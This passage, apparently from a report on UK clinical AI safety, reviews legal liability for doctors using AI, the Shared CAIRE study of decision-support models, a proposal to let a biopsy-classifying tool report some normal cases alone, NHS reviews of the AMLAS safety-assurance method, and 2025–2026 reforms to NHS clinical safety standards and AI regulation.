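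Lawyers have since been less concerned, though not in direct reply to York. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the group concluded that English law can largely deal with such harm without special rules for AI. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement is not binding.

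Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that the Bolam test still applies, so a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision. A doctor is therefore not liable merely because the advice turned out to be wrong. It adds that NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care, which they cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else, so a patient may be able to pursue the trust itself. Refusing to use AI may not protect doctors for long, however. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it.

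Official opinion on product liability is closer to York's. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposes updating producers' defences for digital products. York's account of the developer's advantage is therefore well supported. It is less certain how often doctors will become liability sinks, because that depends on how courts apply the Bolam test to a doctor who followed advice that nobody could fully explain.

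### Shared CAIRE

Lawton and his co-authors also suggested changing the tools. Software for diabetes, for example, might predict the results of each treatment and leave the choice to doctor and patient. The Shared CAIRE project compared this arrangement with others. Lawton, Porter and Habli reported the results in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (2025), a white paper written with ten colleagues. The project defined six models of decision support, or ways of dividing the work between doctor, patient and software, including a baseline that used no AI.

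| Model | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Doctor and patient decide without AI |
| 2. Prevalent | The AI recommends a treatment, which the doctor accepts or replaces |
| 3. No recommendation | The AI shows relevant information, such as risk figures |
| 4. Recommendation with information | The AI shows both |
| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | The patient agrees a decision with a chatbot; the doctor signs it off or arranges a consultation |
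| 6. Conversational, for quality | The patient talks to a chatbot; the doctor reads the conversation and a recommendation, then sees the patient |

The University of York's *Doctor Says No* (2024) describes 63 simulated consultations with actors as patients. Twenty-one clinicians, from specialty trainees to consultants, each worked through three cases using three of the models. Diabetes doctors had to decide whether a patient should start insulin, and obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean section. The researchers wrote the AI's output in advance and displayed it in a realistic copy of an electronic patient record. The clinicians learned only afterwards that the AI was not real. In each specialty, the AI's recommendation matched clinical guidance in one scenario, conflicted with it in another and oversimplified the case in a third.

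The clinicians generally preferred to receive information without a recommendation. They liked having risk figures but wanted to know where the numbers came from. Disagreeing with the AI unsettled them, and one obstetrician said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." When a patient had already agreed a decision with the chatbot, every clinician chose to see the patient instead of signing off the decision, which removed most of the time the chatbot was meant to save.

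All the clinicians thought that a clinician would be liable if the patient came to harm, but the outside doctors who reviewed transcripts named the clinician as responsible in only 30 of 67 answers. Lawton and colleagues worry that fear of liability will lead to "algorithmic deference", where doctors follow advice they think is inferior because a court might otherwise ask why they rejected it. Unlike automation bias, this can happen even when doctors do not trust the advice.

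The white paper makes seven recommendations:

1. AI tools should give clinicians information, not recommendations.
2. Product liability law should change before hospitals deploy tools that make recommendations.
3. AI companies should give clinicians enough training and information to accept responsibility for using a tool.
4. Nobody should treat an AI tool as a senior colleague to whom clinicians must defer.
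5. Clinicians should use informed discretion about telling patients that they have used AI.
6. Developers should design tools together with the people who will use them.
7. Tools should provide enough information to earn trust but not so much that it distracts from the patient.

The first recommendation has less evidence behind it than its prominence suggests. No clinician tried all six models, and the white paper supports the preference with quotations instead of a count of the clinicians who shared it. The AI's recommendation was also wrong or too simple in four of the six scenarios, so the clinicians had good reason to prefer a version that made none. They might feel differently about a tool that was usually right. The white paper also does not show which model led to better decisions. It reports that the reviewers agreed with 73% of the outcomes across all the models combined.

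Removing the AI's recommendation may not solve the problem of understanding either. Smith and colleagues point out that a doctor who sees only probabilities from an opaque system can't easily tell when those probabilities are wrong, though they accept that the difficulty may be smaller without a recommendation. The legal case for removing it is firmer, but the advice is awkward for the group's own work. The AI Clinician and York's 2021 sepsis model both recommend doses, so hospitals that followed the advice would not deploy either until the law changed.

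The fifth recommendation also goes beyond its evidence. The actors reported hearing about the AI in only 12 of 53 consultations, and most did not mind. But they were playing patients, with no real birth or illness at stake, and some still wanted to be told when the decision was important.

### Letting AI decide some cases alone

Jia, Porter, Lawton and Habli, who co-wrote the white paper, also contributed to a proposal to take clinicians out of some decisions altogether. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending each case down one of three routes: the AI decides alone, a clinician decides alone, or a clinician decides with the AI's help. Earlier schemes of this kind relied mainly on the AI's prediction and its confidence. One such scheme, tested in a retrospective study of breast screening that the paper cites,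 raised sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with radiologists working unaided. The proposal would also take into account the type of task, the patient's circumstances, the seriousness of the decision, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians.

Their example is COBIx, a tool that sorts images of large bowel biopsies into one normal and four abnormal categories.

| Case | Who reports it |
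|---|---|
| The image is poor, or the patient has had a transplant and may have a rare disease the tool cannot recognise | Pathologist |
| COBIx is confident that the biopsy is normal, and the endoscopy (the camera examination) was normal | AI alone |
| COBIx is confident that the biopsy is normal, but the endoscopy was abnormal | Pathologist |
| COBIx is confident that the biopsy is abnormal | Pathologist, with the AI's classification |
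| COBIx is not confident | Pathologist, who can ask for the AI's prediction |

The AI would probably save pathologists only a modest amount of work. Large bowel biopsies make up about 10% of laboratories' tissue samples, and 30–40% of them are normal, so the AI could report at most 3–4% of all samples on its own. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that normal cases are probably the quickest for pathologists to report, so the share of working time saved would be even smaller.

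The proposal broadly fits the group's 2020 diagnosis. If a doctor's approval adds little because the doctor either repeats the work or approves the result without checking it, it may be more honest to remove the approval where the AI is reliable and save the doctor's attention for other cases. Jia and her co-authors consider pathology much better suited to this than intensive care, where patients' conditions vary and treatment needs constant adjustment. A patient's preferences also matter less in a biopsy report than in a decision about insulin or childbirth. Even so, the proposal conflicts with the white paper's advice that, for now, AI tools are suitable only to augment human decisions. There is strong resistance elsewhere too. One participant said "we don't like autonomy here" in the interview study *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026).

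Delegation would also move the liability problem without solving it. If the AI misses a cancer, no pathologist will have read the slide, so none can be blamed. The patient might have to rely on product liability law, which the York group considers inadequate, or on the hospital's own duty of care. Jia and her co-authors add that clinicians employed by the manufacturer to audit the AI's reports could themselves become liability sinks.

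The COBIx scheme is still a design and has no trial results. Three of the eight authors have ties to the pathology company Histofy, which two of them co-founded. Before using the scheme, a hospital would need evidence that the tool's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. But that is an average, like an accuracy score, so it could hide missed cases of a rare disease. Jia and her co-authors also want long-term follow-up of patients, checks that no demographic group does worse, and a way to measure the effect on trainees, who learn what normal tissue looks like from the cases the AI would take away.

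Pathologists would also have to recheck a large sample of the slides the AI had classified as normal, because otherwise nobody would notice any disease it had missed. If they rechecked 3,000 and found no missed disease, the true miss rate among these slides could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

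## Safety assurance in NHS practice

Most of the evidence for a safety case has to come from the companies that build AI tools. In 2022 NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's national IT systems, published a review of how well AMLAS suited two such companies. The review was part of SAFR, an AAIP-funded project to help manufacturers and hospitals assure machine learning in healthcare.

### Two companies review AMLAS

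Laher and colleagues approached only companies whose products were in use or nearly ready. Kheiron Medical Technologies made the breast-screening tool, which was meant to replace one of the two people who read each mammogram. Health Navigator made the model that predicts unplanned care, and its staff coached the highest-risk patients in managing their health.

Shakir Laher, a safety engineer at NHS Digital, turned the AMLAS guidance into a list of questions, quoting the guidance where he could and asking the companies whether they agreed. The researchers then held three one-hour online workshops with each company. Neither company built a model or wrote a safety case with AMLAS for the review, so the results show whether developers found the method workable, not whether it makes products safer. The reviewers weren't independent, since the co-authors included employees of both companies and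 Habli, who had helped to write AMLAS.

The companies already did much of what AMLAS sets out. Both accepted that a safety analysis of the whole service should come first, and both kept some data back for testing. Kheiron ran its model at each new screening site and recalibrated it if necessary. It froze the model before use and monitored it afterwards. A team from several disciplines had to approve any change that affected the safety of the wider system. Kheiron was also preparing a safety case under DCB0129 and had told hospitals to complete their own work under DCB0160.

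The main difference was that the two companies started with performance targets, whereas developers who follow AMLAS derive safety targets from possible harm to patients. Health Navigator, for example, wanted an "area under the curve" above 0.80, which means that, given one patient who will need unplanned care and one who won't, the model gives the first a higher score more than 80% of the time. This figure does not measure how many patients the model misses at the cut-off the company uses. Health Navigator's other target, no missed patients in extreme events such as deaths, is much closer to a safety requirement because it addresses the error that matters for safety.

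The workshops produced several proposals for adapting AMLAS to healthcare, along with some questions that the group could not settle.

| Subject | What the companies did or reported | Proposal or open question |
|---|---|---|
| Performance targets | Both inferred safety mainly from performance | Explain how each target relates to safety in the wider service |
| Clinical expertise | Clinicians' time is hard to obtain | State where clinicians must take part |
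| Data | Neither set explicit safety requirements for its data | Decide where AMLAS should deal with data that change over time |
| Development log | Neither used one as part of a safety process | Record the changes that matter most and automate most of the logging |
| Verification | Health Navigator said extra data might be hard to get | Test for unfair results in vulnerable groups of patients |
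| Deployment | Kheiron involved hospitals and their clinicians heavily | Give the hospital an explicit role |
| Monitoring and updates | Both expected to track changes to their models | Add stages after deployment |

The data problem is harder to solve than the table suggests. Both companies obtained their data from partner healthcare organisations, so people who rarely attend might be missing. If the test data come from the same organisations, those people will be missing from the test as well, and a good result will be weak evidence of how well the system works for them. Keeping the test data hidden from the developers, as AMLAS requires, does not fix this.

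The companies also worried about the workload. Health Navigator warned that machine-learning engineers might see safety as extra work "that takes them away from their core role". It suggested that they log only changes to the parts of the process that most affect performance. That would save time, but a change with little effect on average performance can still greatly affect a small group of patients. Laher and colleagues suggested linking the logged changes to the safety requirements, which would help only if the engineers had logged the changes relevant to safety.

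The review concluded that AMLAS was appropriate for healthcare if developers also had guidance specific to the field. According to the University of York's *Supporting technology adopters to assure the safety of the autonomous systems*, Laher then extended AMLAS for people who adopt AI, such as clinicians, and NHS Digital was to host the guidance on its website. Laher, a former master's student of Habli's, praised the York programme for explaining how to do the work as well as what to do. He thought NHS Digital might have developed a similar process itself, but more slowly, because it had no dedicated resources.

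### The service around the software

Mark Sujan's research focused on the parts of the service that AMLAS takes as given. One of his projects concerned intravenous infusions in intensive care, where a nurse programs a pump to deliver a drug at a set rate. If an AI system adjusts the rate all night and then returns control to the nurse because it cannot handle a situation, the nurse needs to know quickly what it has been doing and why. A pump that works as designed can therefore contribute to harm if the handover is poor or the nurse has stopped following the patient's condition closely.

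In 2022 Sujan, Habli and two colleagues published interviews with 26 people, including patients, hospital staff, technology developers and regulators, using an AI infusion pump as the example. They concluded that safety assurance was too focused on the technology and should cover the whole system of care. They also found that developers needed to know more about existing safety standards, and that other industries' experience of automation offered little help in understanding how AI affects the relationship between patients and clinicians. Interviews can reveal hazards that engineers have overlooked, but they cannot show how often those hazards occur.

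Sujan's ambulance study, whose protocol was also published in 2022, concerned software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Call operators miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital, which delays resuscitation. The researchers planned to interview people in the Welsh Ambulance Service about the software's safety and to write a clinical safety case for it. This was more demanding than the AMLAS workshops because it involved a specific product in a specific service, but the plan did not include a trial of whether patients did better.

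Sujan was also the lead author of a journal article introducing BS 30440, a British standard for validating healthcare AI that the British Standards Institution published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for developers that cover a product from the first idea to monitoring in use, and an outside auditor can check whether they have been met. Hospitals can ask suppliers to meet the standard, but it is voluntary. The British Standards Institution was also a partner in SAFR, but this does not show how much of the standard came from York.

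### Safety cases as paperwork

Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work largely as paperwork. They missed design flaws that a careful analysis should have caught, and the finished safety case made matters worse by giving people a reason to stop looking.

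People arguing that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their argument. Commercial pressure makes this worse, since a company that has spent years on a product is reluctant to discover that it cannot sell it. Even a clear diagram of the argument offers little protection against this bias unless a sceptical reader has the time and authority to act on gaps in the argument.

York researchers acknowledged the problem in a 2016 review of safety cases in six British industries, before they turned to clinical AI. Sujan, Habli and colleagues reported criticism that the practice had at times encouraged box-ticking and weakened safety management. They thought the danger might be greater in healthcare, where safety management was arguably less mature. They argued that healthcare organisations should use safety cases mainly to set out and understand their risks, rather than to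 prove to a regulator that a service is acceptably safe.

That answer is sensible, but it is in some tension with requiring a safety case before an AI tool enters clinical use. If a company needs an accepted safety case to sell its product, it has a strong incentive to write whatever will get the case accepted. The hidden test data and clinical review in AMLAS offer some protection, but they cannot ensure that a hospital reads the safety case critically.

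The NHS seems to have this problem. Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, supports keeping the two English standards. But in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026) argues that in practice they have become paperwork that organisations complete to satisfy procurement. He wants to involve patients in the process, include digital safety incidents in the NHS's national system for learning from incidents, and give clinical safety officers more time, authority and protection. The last change is the most relevant to the Nimrod problem, because a safety officer who cannot delay a purchase can do little about a weak safety argument.

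### Compliance with the English standards

In February and March 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking about the digital technologies they used and their compliance with DCB0129 and DCB0160. According to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, 204 organisations replied and 178 provided full or partial data, covering 14,747 deployments. More than 10,000 of these, or about 70%, had no documented safety assurance. In the median organisation, 25.6% of deployed technologies were fully assured.

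The study covered digital health technology in general, so the rate for AI tools may be higher or lower. The figures also do not mean that 10,000 deployments are dangerous, because some of the products may be low-risk and some hospitals may have checked a product without keeping the documents. But a hospital that cannot produce a safety case for its ordinary software is probably not ready to examine one for a neural network.

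Oskrochi and colleagues point out that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. A hospital therefore bears the cost of doing the work but will usually face no consequences for skipping it unless something goes wrong. Ben Jeeves, who chairs Digital Health's council of clinical safety officers, called the findings "alarming" but not surprising.

Some of the researchers returned to the data in 2026 to look for the causes of low compliance. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports that they recommended balancing central safety assessment with local risk management, since some risks depend on how each organisation introduces a technology. Central assessment could save hundreds of hospitals from each checking the same test results, but each hospital would still have to consider its own staffing, equipment and patients. The study left out primary care and adult social care, so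 compliance there remains unknown.

### The rules in late 2026

NHS England describes DCB0129 and DCB0160 as mandatory, but explains that health and care bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Since July 2025 the law has provided for a stronger duty to comply with such information standards, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. Neither change applies to the 2018 versions. NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers, so the next versions could have much more legal force even if their text changes little.

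The review of the standards began in December 2024, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. Every group wanted the requirements to remain mandatory, and the participants concluded that no existing standard could replace them. They also identified gaps in how the standards cover AI and monitoring after deployment, and considered the arrangements for compliance inadequate. Many favoured tiered requirements, with more demanding checks for riskier products.

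The public consultation that followed contained 41 questions. One, in the optional final part, was whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. NHS England expected any changes to the standards themselves to come mainly from answers to the middle part, which included questions on risk tiers, the required safety documents and whether the standards cover a product's whole life. These all matter for AI, and respondents could also propose new requirements. Still, the questionnaire's layout suggests that NHS England may deal with AI largely through guidance, which would be quicker to update but easier for a busy hospital to ignore.

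The consultation also covered the role of safety officers. Focus groups had reported that officers' skills and support varied between organisations, and the questionnaire listed protected time and access to technical specialists among the possible remedies. Safety officers are currently registered health or care professionals, who may know a great deal about patients but little about how a model can fail. NHS England asked whether experienced people without that registration should be able to take the role. A machine-learning engineer might spot a flaw in the test data that a nurse would miss, but the nurse would be more likely to notice that the proposed workflow would not work on a night shift.

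NHS England has not yet finalised the new text. It plans to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach, and has said that some guidance and templates could change quickly while other work will take longer.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advised the government on how to regulate AI across the UK, recommended a wider set of reforms. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published the Commission's 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The Commission's remit went beyond devices to include accountability, clinical practice and how organisations govern AI (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). Its report covers regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency.

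One proposal would authorise new AI models in stages. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to the plates that British learner drivers display. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients among the main recommendations. The Commission also wanted "predictable mechanisms" for developers to talk to regulators early, according to the health technology news site HTN. Early contact might address Lawton's complaint that developers leave the safety case too late.

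These proposals have a good deal in common with York's work, particularly the last stage of AMLAS. But regulators and safety engineers elsewhere hold similar views, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. The MHRA's published summary of the recommendations mentions neither York nor safety cases. The National AI Commission discussed clinical safety standards at its second meeting, alongside device regulation and other existing forms of assurance, but the minutes do not show that it chose to build on them. The commissioners also agreed at that meeting that uncertainty about liability was a significant obstacle to the use of AI in healthcare.

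The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out the government's first priorities and initial steps for each one. On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for testing how to regulate AI medical devices. The Health Research Authority says this phase will focus on monitoring devices after they reach the market. Laher and colleagues had found AMLAS incomplete at this stage.
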